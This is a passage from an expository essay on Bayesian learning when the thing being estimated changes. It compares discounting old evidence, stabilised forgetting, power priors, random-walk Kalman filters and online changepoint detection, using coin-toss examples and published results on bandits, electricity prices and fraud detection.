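Old evidence can also keep a model's structure from changing. In the decision trees that Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy designed, the active points in a leaf with w active and ν retired points carry w/(w + ν) of the weight, the same n-to-m proportion as before. With ten active points and 990 retired ones, that share is 1%.

One experiment tested how this affects a tree's depth by changing the function that the trees had to learn. The function was fairly simple for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000 it included a strong interaction between two of the inputs, which takes many splits to capture, and then the interaction was removed. The experiment compared a tree that kept all its data with two trees that each kept 100 active points. Only one of those two discounted its retired points.

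All three trees grew deeper when the function became more complex. When it became simple again, only the tree with discounting became shallower. One of the other two had kept every raw data point, so the loss of detail in the stored totals can't fully explain why they stayed deep. Unlike the tree with discounting, both counted old points as much as new ones. However, the comparison measured depth rather than prediction error, and a tree with unnecessary splits may still predict reasonably well.

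### How this differs from a mistaken prior

A strong baseline prior can slow a learner down in just the same way. Someone who starts with Beta(76, 26) on a hunch, and then tosses a coin that has always had a bias of 25%, will also need 100 tosses to reach 50% and 908 to reach 30%. The two situations differ in what more data do. The hunch is worth 102 tosses and never any more, so after 10,000 real tosses it makes up only about 1% of the evidence weight. The approximation that Esponda and colleagues use for the posterior after t observations shows the same thing in general:

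posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−t × K(θ))

where K(θ) is the average divergence of θ from the history so far. The prior is a fixed factor, while the exponent grows with t.

Shalizi gives the usual reason not to worry much about the choice of prior, which is that the subjective element matters less if learners with different priors quickly reach the same posterior. But learners can agree and still all be slow to notice a change. For example, if one learner starts with the uniform prior and another with the badly mistaken Beta(20, 80), their estimates after 10,000 tosses of the 75% coin are 75.0% and 74.5%. If someone then swaps the coin, the first learner needs 10,000 new tosses to reach 50% and the second needs 9,880. Both are slow to adjust because of the same old tosses that corrected the second learner's prior.

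A flatter baseline prior barely helps a learner with a long history, unless the original prior ruled out the truth. No amount of data can correct a prior like that, so a learner certain that the bias is at least 50% will never conclude that it is 25%. To recover faster, the learner has to give some of its old tosses less weight or leave them out of its estimate for the new coin.

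## The case for discounting old evidence

A learner can reduce the influence of old tosses by multiplying its stored totals by a discount factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, before it counts each new toss. It still stores only two numbers. The main attraction of discounting is that it works without information about whether or when the coin has changed, whereas the defence of static updating worked only if the learner got that information in time.

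### The discounted update

For the coin, the update has two steps:

1. Multiply both totals by λ, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(λa, λb).
2. Add one to the first number if the new toss is a head, or to the second if it is a tail.

With λ = 0.9, the first step takes a learner from Beta(76, 26) to Beta(68.4, 23.4). The mean is still 74.5%, but the evidence weight drops from 102 to 91.8. If the next toss is a tail, the learner moves to Beta(68.4, 24.4) and its estimate falls to 73.7%, against 73.8% under static updating. The difference is tiny at first, but the discount compounds, so a toss from ten steps ago counts as 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35 of a toss, and one from fifty steps ago as 0.005.

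The same steps work for other conjugate models. The weather learner that held Dirichlet(7, 4, 2) for sunny, cloudy and rainy days would move to Dirichlet(6.3, 3.6, 2.8) after another rainy day, which gives rain a probability of 22%. For readings with normal errors of known variance σ², the totals are the evidence weight N and the sum of the readings:

N → λN + 1  sum → λ × sum + x

The mean is the sum divided by N, and the variance is σ²/N, so the discounting step does not change the mean but divides the variance by λ. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) uses a discounted count and a discounted average of this kind for each option the learner can choose.

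Discounting brings the stock trader's estimate much closer to the true value. On day 40, 20 days after the price rose to around $20, static updating put the mean at about $15. With λ = 0.9, the mean would be about $18.92, with a standard deviation of 32 cents. The trader would still be too confident, since the true value is more than three standard deviations from that estimate.

In *Simultaneous State Estimation and Online Model Learning in a Soft Robotic System*, Ewering, Bartholdt and colleagues (2026) give the rule for discounting old evidence in a larger conjugate model that learns a regression and its noise level together. They suggest using it for long runs but did not test it on their five seconds of robot data.

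### Effective memory

Each update changes the evidence weight from N to λN + 1. The weight stops changing when N = λN + 1, which gives

N = 1/(1 − λ)

The weights of all past tosses, 1 + λ + λ² + …, add up to the same number, 1/(1 − λ). This limit is the learner's effective memory, which is 10 tosses for λ = 0.9 and 50 for λ = 0.98, however long the history. The learner's total weight of evidence rises towards the limit if it starts below and falls towards it if it starts above, as it does for a learner who holds Beta(76, 26).

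With λ = 1 there is no limit, and the rule is static updating. With λ = 0 the learner discards everything before the latest toss. After a head it would hold Beta(1, 0), which isn't a proper distribution, and it would predict another head with certainty.

### The coin after a long history

Suppose the learner has watched the 75% coin for long enough that its evidence weight has settled at the limit. The update then simplifies to

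new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × x

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The learning rate is 1 − λ and no longer falls. After the swap, each toss multiplies the expected error by λ, so after m tosses of the new coin the expected estimate is

0.25 + 0.5 × λ^m

The table compares the resulting delays with those of static updating.

| Learner | New tosses to reach 50% | New tosses to reach 30% |
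|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9, any long history | 7 | 22 |
| λ = 0.98, any long history | 35 | 114 |
| Static, 100 old tosses | 100 | 908 |
| Static, 1,000 old tosses | 1,000 | 9,008 |

The length of the history no longer matters once it is much longer than the effective memory. With λ = 0.98 and only 100 tosses before the swap, the evidence weight is still about 44, and the learner reaches 50% slightly sooner, after 31 tosses. But the discounting has to start before the change. If the learner counted the first 100 tosses in full and began discounting at λ = 0.9 only at the swap, it would need 23 tosses to reach 50% instead of 7.

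Discounting also makes the learner less confident while its estimate is wrong. When the estimate passes 50%, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points for λ = 0.9, so the true value is only 1.7 standard deviations away, compared with 7.1 for the static learner with 100 old tosses. The drawback is that the estimate keeps fluctuating even if the coin never changes.

### Three rules that sound alike

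"Discounting the past" can mean at least three different calculations, and people often confuse them.

The update above shrinks all the counts, including those from the baseline prior. Exponential forgetting in recursive regression works the same way. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives a formula in which the penalty for differing from the starting estimate shrinks along with the weight on old data.

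Another option is to raise the whole density to the power λ. Since the Beta density has exponents a − 1 and b − 1, this turns Beta(a, b) into

Beta(λ(a − 1) + 1, λ(b − 1) + 1)

Raising the density to a power λ keeps the peak of the distribution where it was, whereas shrinking the counts keeps the mean. The two rules agree if the learner describes the coin by the logarithm of the odds of heads instead of by θ. The density then has exponents a and b, and raising it to the power λ gives Beta(λa, λb), the same result as multiplying the counts by λ. The effect of raising the density to a power therefore depends on the scale used to describe the coin.

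The remaining possibility is to discount only the likelihoods of past data and leave the baseline prior at full strength. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, do this. Their learner keeps discounted totals of successes S and failures F, and adds the baseline numbers a₀ and b₀ afresh whenever it needs a distribution:

Beta(a₀ + S, b₀ + F)

This gives the same result as raising the density over θ to a power if the baseline prior is uniform, because that leaves a flat density flat. All three rules differ when the baseline prior is stronger. The table uses Beta(20, 20), λ = 0.9 and expected counts.

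| What the learner discounts | After many tosses of the 75% coin | Estimate | After many steps without a toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the counts | Beta(7.5, 2.5) | 75% | Beta(0, 0) |
| The whole density over θ | Beta(8.5, 3.5) | 71% | Beta(1, 1) |
| Only the past data | Beta(27.5, 22.5) | 55% | Beta(20, 20) |

The 55% is a serious error that more tosses won't correct, although they would under static updating. The data can never count for more than ten tosses, so a baseline prior equivalent to forty always outweighs them. Even a uniform prior slows the learner a little. With that prior and λ = 0.9, the estimate still crosses 50% after 7 tosses of the new coin, but it takes 38 to reach 30%.

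Shrinking all the counts has the opposite fault, because the learner can end up giving almost no probability to outcomes that are still possible. Suppose a learner with a uniform baseline prior sees 100 heads in a row. A static learner gives tails on the next toss a probability of 1 in 102. If the learner shrinks all its counts at λ = 0.9, the single tail from its baseline prior shrinks almost to zero, and the probability is about 1 in 380,000. If it discounts only the data, the probability is 1 in 12. When rare outcomes are important, I think the choice between these rules matters at least as much as the choice of λ.

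Even a single paper can mix the rules. Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy keep the baseline prior at full strength when they first write the discounted prior for their trees, but their update for categories multiplies the whole Dirichlet by λ, including the baseline counts.

Raj and Kalyani wanted Thompson sampling to return more often to options that once looked poor. Their learner discounts the totals for every option at every step, including the options it didn't choose. With a uniform baseline prior, an option with 5 successes and 15 failures has a posterior mean of 27% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If λ = 0.9 and the option goes untried for 20 steps, the mean rises to 36% and the standard deviation to 21 points. The random draws for that option now vary much more, so eventually one is high enough for the learner to try it again.

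### Stabilised forgetting

The three rules turn out to be special cases of one formula. Stabilised forgetting pulls the learner's belief towards an alternative distribution that someone has chosen in advance:

new prior ∝ (old posterior)^λ × (alternative)^(1−λ)

The learner then updates on the next observation as usual. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) traces this family of methods to work by Kulhavý and Zarrop in 1993. Azizi and Quinn, in *Approximate Bayesian Filtering Using Stabilized Forgetting*, show that for exponential families the formula simply averages the stored totals. If the alternative is Beta(a*, b*), the forgetting step for the coin is

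Beta(a, b) → Beta(λa + (1 − λ)a*, λb + (1 − λ)b*)

This is the same as raising the density over θ to a power if the alternative is the uniform distribution, and the same as discounting only the past data if the alternative is the baseline prior. Shrinking all the counts is the limiting case in which the alternative is Beta(0, 0), which is equivalent to having seen no tosses. The last column of the table above lists these three alternatives.

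The formula also has a justification that doesn't depend on the coin. Among all distributions g, the new prior is the one that minimises

λ D(g‖old posterior) + (1 − λ) D(g‖alternative)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the best compromise between believing that nothing has changed and falling back on the alternative, with λ as the weight on the first. The result does not say what λ or the alternative should be. In Azizi and Quinn's simulations of a drifting quantity, a Kalman filter that knew how the quantity moved tracked it best, but stabilised forgetting needs no such knowledge.

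The alternative can reflect prior knowledge. A gambler who knows that most coins in the house favour tails could use Beta(2, 6), and the estimated chance of heads would then drift towards 25% whenever there were no fresh tosses. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) also adds two fixed numbers for the alternative to the usual Beta update. In its simulation with drifting success probabilities, the modified learner kept performing reasonably while ordinary Thompson sampling got worse.

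### Power priors

Statisticians who run clinical trials have a similar problem. They may have data from an earlier trial that resembles the current one but doesn't match it exactly. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior for this purpose in 2000. As Kimura and Bondell (2025), in *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data*, define it, one raises the likelihood of the historical data to a power between 0 and 1 and multiplies by the baseline prior:

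power prior ∝ (likelihood of old data)^λ × baseline prior

*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the result for a coin in closed form. The statistician multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by λ, then adds them to the baseline numbers and the new counts. Suppose the old data are the 100 tosses with 75 heads, the new data are ten tosses with three heads, and the baseline prior is uniform.

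| Power | Posterior | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the old tosses) | Beta(4, 8) | 33% |
| 0.1 | Beta(11.5, 10.5) | 52% |
| 1 (count them in full) | Beta(79, 33) | 71% |

Here every old toss counts as a tenth of a toss, whether it was the first or the hundredth. Repeating the discount after each observation makes older tosses count for less than recent ones. Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy describe their discounted priors as members of this family.

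Kimura and Bondell restate a theorem of Ibrahim and colleagues that is closely related to the one for stabilised forgetting. The posterior from a power prior minimises a weighted sum of two divergences, one from the posterior that ignores the old data and one from the posterior that counts them in full. Kimura and Bondell note that this compromise can be sensitive to outliers and to conflict between the old and new data. They propose a version based on a wider family of divergences, but its posterior is generally not a Beta distribution, so the learner loses the simple update that made conjugate priors attractive. Other statisticians treat the power as unknown and give it its own prior.

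### Electricity prices, card fraud and a rotating target

In 2012, Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy tested whether discounting helps on real data, using their decision trees and discounting only the retired points. With λ = 0.8, the retired points in a leaf could never together count as more than five points.

One data set covered 27,552 half-hour periods in the New South Wales electricity market, and the task was to predict whether the price would be up or down relative to the last 24 hours. Another held 100,000 credit card transactions that experts had marked as legitimate or fraudulent. The third was artificial, with two classes that no straight line could separate. The pattern they formed slowly rotated, so old examples became misleading, not just irrelevant. The learner always predicted the next label before seeing it.

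The table gives accuracy and AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Learner | Electricity: accuracy | Electricity: AUC | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: AUC | Rotating: accuracy | Rotating: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, λ = 1 | 0.724 | 0.761 | 0.971 | 0.724 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
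| Trees, λ = 0.8 | 0.808 | 0.880 | 0.982 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.668 |
| Rival with adaptive forgetting | 0.873 | 0.924 | 0.983 | 0.973 | 0.560 | 0.504 |

The fraud result is the most impressive. The discounted trees were far better at ranking frauds above honest payments, although accuracy barely changed, as expected when nearly all transactions are legitimate. The rival, which fits a normal distribution to each class and adjusts its own rate of forgetting, did better still on both real data sets. But it is a different kind of classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from adjusting the rate.

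The evidence from the rotating task is mixed. Discounting raised the AUC but lowered accuracy from 0.656 to 0.609. The static trees and another competitor both had an accuracy of 0.656 with an AUC close to chance, which suggests that they were mostly predicting the more common class. The discounted trees had learned something about the pattern, but their yes-or-no predictions were less accurate.

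The electricity result needs more caution than it usually gets, because the labels come in long runs of "up" and "down", so anything that favours recent labels will do well. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed that always repeating the last label gives 85% accuracy on a longer version of these data, with 45,312 periods. Even a classifier that restarts at random moments gets more accurate the more often it restarts. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) found that repeating the last label beat a standard classifier with drift detection, by 85.33% to 81.23%. The versions of the data differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the discounted trees' 80.8% may be due more to these runs than to any change in how prices respond to demand.

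In all of these tests, the trees retired their oldest points first. Selective retirement worked well on stable data but can backfire under drift. The learner may keep an obsolete point because it no longer fits the model and therefore looks surprising.

### Bandits with moving payoffs

Later work has brought mathematical guarantees. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Sequential Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Linear Contextual Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, each described by a list of d numbers. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the weights are unknown and change over time. Their learner holds a normal distribution over the weights. At each step it discounts the past data and restores the baseline prior:

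new precision = λ × old precision + information from the new reward + (1 − λ) × baseline precision

Raising each past likelihood to a power that shrinks as the observation ages amounts to stabilised forgetting towards the baseline prior.

They measure performance by regret, the total expected reward lost by not choosing the best option in every round. Let T be the number of rounds and B the total distance that the true weights move. Unless there is almost no drift, the regret grows no faster than

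d^(3/4) × B^(1/4) × T^(3/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. If the total movement B stays fixed as T grows, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the weights keep moving at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T and the bound allows a constant loss per round, which is reasonable for a target that never stops.

The bound matches the best earlier one for discounting methods. It is larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of (dT/B)^(1/12), which is small in practice, about 3 when dT/B is a million. A more complicated algorithm that periodically restarts reaches the minimum. Whether smooth discounting can also reach it is an open question.

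Werge and colleagues also ran simulations with 4,000 rounds and 48 options. The true weights jumped every 1,000 rounds in one set and moved gradually in the other. With 16 numbers per option and sudden jumps, their version of Thompson sampling had an average regret of 720, compared with 1,077 for an earlier discounted version. But their method that adds a fixed bonus for uncertainty, instead of choosing at random, did worse than both of its discounted competitors in the same setting. Every method discounted old data, so the simulations compare kinds of discounting but don't measure the gain over static updating. The learners also received a λ calculated from the true amount of drift, which nobody would know in practice.

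The choice between the three rules also depends on how good the baseline prior is, because a learner that keeps restoring this prior needs a sensible one. Werge and colleagues tested baseline priors centred far from zero, while the true weights were always within 1 of zero. Regret rose moderately when the prior was centred at a distance of 10, and could rise severely at a distance of 100.

### Fraud detection at Amazon

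*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to combine the scores of several fraud detectors. The system weights each detector and adjusts the weights as Amazon learns which orders were fraudulent. Fraudsters change their tactics in response to earlier decisions, so old cases quickly become less useful.

FraudFox forgets by amplifying new evidence instead of shrinking the old. It multiplies the usual correction to the weights by a number a. Setting a = 1 gives the standard update, with no forgetting. When a is above 1, each new order moves the weights further and leaves more uncertainty than the standard update would. When a is above 2, the uncertainty grows with each order.

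Unlike a constant discount factor, a fixed a between 1 and 2 still lets the uncertainty shrink with every order, so the learning rate keeps falling. In the normal model with known noise, for instance, a = 1.5 gives a learning rate of about 2/n after n readings instead of 1/n. Halving the error after a change then takes about 0.4n new readings rather than n, but this delay still grows with the length of the history, which a constant λ would prevent.

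In a synthetic test, Butler and colleagues gave FraudFox one nearly perfect detector and one nearly useless one, then swapped them at step 30. The version with fixed weights never recovered, while both adaptive versions did, and the one with forgetting recovered sooner. The company's own data show a drop in fraud losses after FraudFox went live, but Butler and colleagues present it only as a smoothed graph without numbers. The graph compares FraudFox with not adjusting the weights, so the drop could come from ordinary updating as much as from forgetting.

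## The case for modelling change explicitly

Discounting weakens old evidence without modelling how the coin might change. Many statisticians would rather model the change explicitly. They think a learner who suspects that the coin may change should assign probabilities to the ways it could change, then apply Bayes' rule as usual. The two-coin model in the defence of static updating did this for a learner who knew when the swap took place, and the same approach works for a learner who doesn't know. The learner then needs no separate rule for forgetting, because old tosses lose weight only to the extent that the coin may have changed since.

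### Predict, then update

Write θₜ for the coin's bias at toss t. As well as a prior and a likelihood, the learner now needs a distribution p(θₜ | θₜ₋₁) for how the bias may move between one toss and the next. Each toss then takes two steps:

1. Predict where the bias may have moved: p(θₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(θₜ | θₜ₋₁) p(θₜ₋₁ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) dθₜ₋₁
2. Update on the new toss: p(θₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | θₜ) p(θₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

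If the bias can't change, the first step leaves the distribution unchanged and the second is static updating. If the bias can change, the first step usually spreads the distribution out, so the new toss has more influence.

The first step can break conjugacy, because adding a small random movement to a Beta distribution doesn't give another Beta distribution. Gradual drift is easiest to work out for readings with normal errors, because a normal distribution stays normal when the movement added to it is also normal.

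### The learning rate under gradual drift

The simplest model of gradual drift is a random walk. Between readings, the unknown quantity moves by a normal amount with mean zero and variance W, and each reading has errors with variance V. Let C be the learner's variance after the last reading. The predict step leaves the mean alone and raises the variance to P = C + W. For the update step, *The Kalman Filter*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives

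K = P / (P + V)  new estimate = old estimate + K × (x − old estimate)  new C = (1 − K)P

K is the learning rate, which engineers call the gain. Under static updating W is zero, and K falls towards zero as readings accumulate. With drift, every reading lowers the variance and every predict step raises it again, until the two effects balance. At that point C = (1 − K)P = KV, so P = KV + W. Substituting this into the formula for K gives

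K²V + KW − W = 0

With V = 1 and W = 0.01, the positive solution is K ≈ 0.095. A learner that starts with a variance of 1 gets close to this rate quickly. Its learning rate is 0.120 at the tenth reading and 0.098 at the twentieth, while the static rates are 0.091 and 0.048. By the hundredth reading, the learner's rate has settled at 0.095, while the static rate has fallen below 0.01.

The settled update is (1 − K) × old estimate + K × x. This is the discounted update from the previous section with λ = 1 − K, or about 0.905. So in the long run, a learner who discounts at 0.905 updates the same way as one who believes that the quantity drifts by about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation between readings. Forecasters call this formula exponential smoothing. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* explains that the level never changes when the learning rate is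 zero, and that the series is a random walk when the rate is one, so the best forecast is then the latest observation.

### Discount factors as drift variances

The drift variance is hard to choose. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, calls it the most difficult quantity to elicit in practice. When the learner tracks several quantities, W is a whole matrix, and different matrices can describe exactly the same observations. *Time series and dynamic linear models* traces Bayesian forecasting with such models to Harrison and Stevens in 1976. The shortcut in the Durham notes comes from Mike West and Jeff Harrison's textbook, which replaces the matrix with a single discount factor. For a random walk, the learner sets

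P = C/λ, which implies W = C × (1 − λ)/λ

This is the discounting step for normal readings, now interpreted as allowing for drift. The notes give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for λ. Once the learning rate has settled, the ends of that range correspond to drift variances of 1/90 and 1/9,900 of the noise variance.

The same reasoning helps to judge whether a discount factor is plausible for the coin. If a learner has discounted at λ = 0.9 for a long time and estimates the bias at 75%, multiplying its totals by 0.9 widens its distribution as much as a random movement of about 4 percentage points in the bias would. At λ = 0.98 the figure is about 0.9 points. For anyone who thinks a coin can't wear down that fast, a λ closer to one is more plausible.

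The implied W shrinks along with C. That causes trouble for long-range forecasts, because repeating the discount at every future step makes the variance grow exponentially. With λ = 0.9 and V = 1, the settled variance is 0.1. Fifty steps ahead, repeated discounting would raise it to 19.4, while a random walk with W fixed at its value for the next step would raise it to only 0.66. The Durham notes recommend using this fixed W for the whole forecast.

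As in static updating for normal readings, the variances don't depend on the data, so neither the random walk nor the constant discount factor makes the learner less certain after a surprise. Suppose the stock trader uses a random walk with W = 0.01, which allows for daily movements of about 10 cents. On day 40, twenty days after the jump to around $20, the trader's estimate is about $18.67 with a standard deviation of 31 cents, so the true mean is still more than four standard deviations away. This is better than the $15 from static updating, but a model of small daily movements is wrong for a $10 jump.

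### A probability for every possible change point

For sudden changes, Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The learner doesn't know the run length, so it gives a probability to every possible value and keeps a separate conjugate posterior for each. It also needs a hazard rate h, the chance of a change at each step. For the coin, each new toss requires five steps:

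1. For each run length, calculate the probability of the new toss from that run's totals. For heads this is a/(a + b).
2. Growth: multiply each run's probability by the result of step 1 and by 1 − h. The run is now one toss longer.
3. Reset: multiply each run's probability by the result of step 1 and by h, add these up, and give the sum to run length zero.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
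5. Add the new toss to the totals of every run that grew, and give run length zero the baseline prior.

The prediction for the next toss is the average of the runs' predictions, weighted by the probability of each run. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, credit Fearnhead and Liu with finding the same method independently in 2007.

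In this version, a reset takes effect from the next toss, so the current toss can't be evidence for it. With a constant hazard rate h, the probability of run length zero is therefore exactly h after every toss, however surprising the toss was. Evidence for a change builds up as the new run predicts later tosses better than the old one.

The learner still discards each toss after counting it, but its run lengths preserve some information about the order. It can therefore distinguish 75 heads followed by 25 tails from the same tosses in a mixed order.

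Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of daily stock returns from the 1970s, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. Each data set needed a different conjugate prior, but the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. In the drilling data, the run length dropped to zero at the visible jumps in the average. These demonstrations included no error rates or competing methods, so they are good evidence that the algorithm is flexible but weak evidence that it is accurate. *BLAST* (2025) still uses the algorithm, adapted to streams of images.

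### Ten tails in a row

Suppose the learner that holds Beta(76, 26) after 100 tosses is sure that the coin hasn't changed so far, allows a 1% chance of a change before each new toss, and would start any new coin from a uniform prior. The next ten tosses are all tails.

If there was no change, the probability of this is

(26/102) × (27/103) × … × (35/111) ≈ 0.0000036

If someone swapped the coin just before the first tail, the uniform prior gives

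(1/2) × (2/3) × … × (10/11) = 1/11 ≈ 0.091

The tails therefore favour the fresh prior by about 25,500 to 1. Before the tails, the odds were 99 to 1 against a change at that moment. Dividing 25,500 by 99 gives odds of about 258 to 1 in favour of a change just before the tails over no change at all.

The swap could also have happened partway through. The full set of probabilities is as follows.

| Last change | Probability | Chance of heads on the next toss |
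|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 68% |
| Before the first tail | 68% | 8% |
| Before the second tail | 20% | 9% |
| Before the third tail | 6% | 10% |
| Before a later tail | 5% | 11% to 33% |
| After the tenth tail | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average probability of heads is just under 10%. A static learner would hold Beta(76, 36) and still give heads a probability of 68%. The change-point learner also adjusts quickly, as its probability of no change falls from 62% after four tails to 36% after five.

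But ten tails in a row is unusually clear evidence. A coin with a 25% chance of heads produces ten tails in ten tosses only about 6% of the time. If three of the ten tosses are heads, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against a change just before the first toss. After twenty tosses with five heads, the odds are about 18 to 1 in favour. So the learner typically needs more than ten tosses to detect this swap, but static updating needs 100 just to bring its estimate down to 50%.

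### The choices such methods share

*A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) describes a wide range of these methods as combinations of five choices, three about the model and two about computation. The model choices are the likelihood, a variable that describes how the process is changing, and the prior for the parameter given that variable and the past data. The computational choices are how to find the posterior for the parameter and how to weight the possible values of the change variable. In the coin example, the change variable is the run length, the learner finds each posterior by conjugate updating, and Bayes' rule gives the weights.

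Changing just the second and third choices gives several familiar methods and one that Duran-Martin and colleagues propose.

| Method | What the learner tracks about change | Prior for the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| Static updating | Nothing | The last posterior |
| Random-walk Kalman filter | Nothing | The last posterior with extra variance |
| Adams and MacKay | Every run length | One posterior per run, or the baseline prior after a change |
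| The proposed hybrid | One run length | A blend of the last posterior and the baseline prior, or the baseline prior alone |

The hybrid is for processes that both drift and jump. After each observation, the learner calculates the probability ν that the current run has continued. If ν is above a chosen threshold, the new mean is ν times the old mean plus (1 − ν) times the baseline mean, and the variance is blended similarly. If ν is below the threshold, the learner resets completely. This resembles stabilised forgetting, except that the amount forgotten depends partly on the latest observation.

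Duran-Martin and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated yes-or-no prediction task. Two hidden numbers determined the probability of each answer. At every step, these numbers had a 99% chance of moving slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a 1% chance of jumping to random values between −2 and 2. When each method could keep only one hypothesis about the run length, the reset-only method made the most mistakes, while the hybrid and two methods for gradual drift did about equally well. Keeping more hypotheses improved the reset-only method, and it outperformed the hybrid once it kept more than three. With three or fewer, it was worse than the hybrid even at its best hazard rate.

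The coin example suggests why a learner needs to keep more than one hypothesis. After the first tail, a learner that can keep only one must choose between the old coin, which gave tails a probability of 25%, and a new coin, which gave it 50%. The tail favours the new coin by a factor of two, but the odds were 99 to 1 against it, so the learner drops the new coin and adds the tail to the old totals. The same happens after every later tail, so even ten in a row don't trigger a reset. If the learner had kept both hypotheses, the evidence for a new coin would have accumulated.

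More hypotheses did not always help. In another simulation, the two hidden numbers moved around a circle in five-degree steps for ten full turns. The hybrid did best, and the reset method could not match it with any number of hypotheses tested, because a process that is always moving has no stable runs to find.

### When the model of change is wrong

Critics of explicit models point out that a learner who was wrong about the coin can just as easily be wrong about how it changes. The learner might assume the wrong hazard rate, for example, but the method tolerates a large error in it. If the coin learner had assumed a 0.01% chance of change per toss instead of 1%, ten tails would give odds of only 2.6 to 1 for a change just before them. After five more tails, this learner would be more certain of the change than the original learner was after ten. A learner can also estimate the hazard rate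 from the data.

Assuming the wrong kind of change is more serious. Duran-Martin and colleagues tested the same four methods on 31,912 hourly records of electricity demand, with settings tuned on roughly the first 13 days. The reset method reset about twice a day until 7 March 2020, when the daily pattern of demand changed, probably because of Covid restrictions. After that it stopped resetting and was slow to adapt, perhaps because the changes weren't abrupt enough to trigger a reset. The random-walk model and the hybrid adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole period. But before running the methods, the researchers had subtracted a moving average with a half-life of 20 hours from the demand figures. This built some discounting into all four methods, so the test doesn't show how they would cope without it.

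Outliers cause the opposite error, a reset when nothing has changed. Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, proves that the ordinary Kalman filter is not robust to outliers. At a learning rate of 0.095, a faulty reading 100 units off moves the filter's estimate by 9.5 units. A run-length learner that assumes normally distributed errors may instead mistake the reading for a change point and abandon a good estimate.

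One remedy is to give surprising readings less weight. In the version Duran-Martin and colleagues tested, a reading four units from the prediction counts half as much as usual, and one twelve units away counts a tenth. The weighting raises the likelihood of the new reading to a power between 0 and 1, much as a power prior does for old data. They simulated a process with a 1% chance of change per step and frequent extreme errors. The standard run-length method kept resetting, and until the first change it did worse than static updating. The version with reduced weights reset less often and had the lowest error of the three.

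Knoblauch and Damoulas (2018), in *Spatio-temporal Bayesian On-line Changepoint Detection with Model Selection*, reply with a learner that considers several models of what happens between changes, and infers which model applies along with the run length. That helps if one of the models is roughly right. But a coin that tends to land the same way up as last time will produce long streaks of heads and tails without changing. If every model treats tosses between changes as independent, the learner may mistake these streaks for a change of coin.

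The best argument for explicit models is that discounting makes assumptions too. Choosing a constant λ implicitly assumes a rate of drift. Making that assumption explicit makes it easier to check against the data and to replace. The assumption may still be wrong, and someone who has no idea how the process changes may reasonably prefer discounting because it is simpler.

### The cost of more hypotheses

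The full run-length method stores a pair of totals for every possible run length, rather than a single pair. After 110 tosses, the learner has 111 pairs and has to update nearly all of them at each step. If the change variable instead marks each past toss as relevant or irrelevant, the number of hypotheses doubles with each toss and exceeds 10³³ after 110.

Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per step then depends on the typical time between changes rather than the length of the history, although the worst case still grows with the history. Alternatively, the learner can keep a fixed number of the most probable hypotheses, as in the comparisons above.

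Both shortcuts are irreversible. In the worked example, four more tails would push the probability of no change below 0.0001, and the learner would then delete the only totals that include the first 100 tosses. This is harmless if someone swapped the coin, but if the tails were a fluke, the learner has to rebuild its estimate from later tosses.

### What a reset throws away

A reset can be a mistake even when the coin has changed. Suppose the new coin lands heads 65% of the time instead of 25%. The old estimate of 74.5% is fairly close, while an estimate from a uniform prior starts at 50% and moves around a lot with the first few tosses. A learner that resets exactly when the coin changes would have a larger average squared error than static updating for the first 41 tosses. With a 25% coin, the reset is better from the first toss.

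The usual reply is that the problem comes from the prior for the new coin, which doesn't have to be uniform. A learner who expects small changes can start the new run near its old estimate. Duran-Martin and colleagues tested a method of this kind on noisy points along a series of curves joined end to end. The method, adapted from later work by Fearnhead and Liu, begins each run from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the learner's current beliefs. It found about the right number of change points but adapted slowly. The hybrid predicted best but found far fewer change points than there were, so the better choice depends on whether someone wants good predictions or the dates of the changes.

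Starting near the old estimate doesn't solve the problem when an earlier coin comes back. Suppose that after the ten tails someone brings back the original 75% coin, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The only totals that include its first 100 tosses also include the ten tails from the other coin. The run-length learner has no hypothesis in which the first coin has returned, and it assigns two swaps, each to an unfamiliar coin, about ten times the probability of no swap. Its estimate for the current coin is Beta(11, 1), which gives heads a probability of 92%, although it once had a far better estimate from 100 tosses of the same coin.

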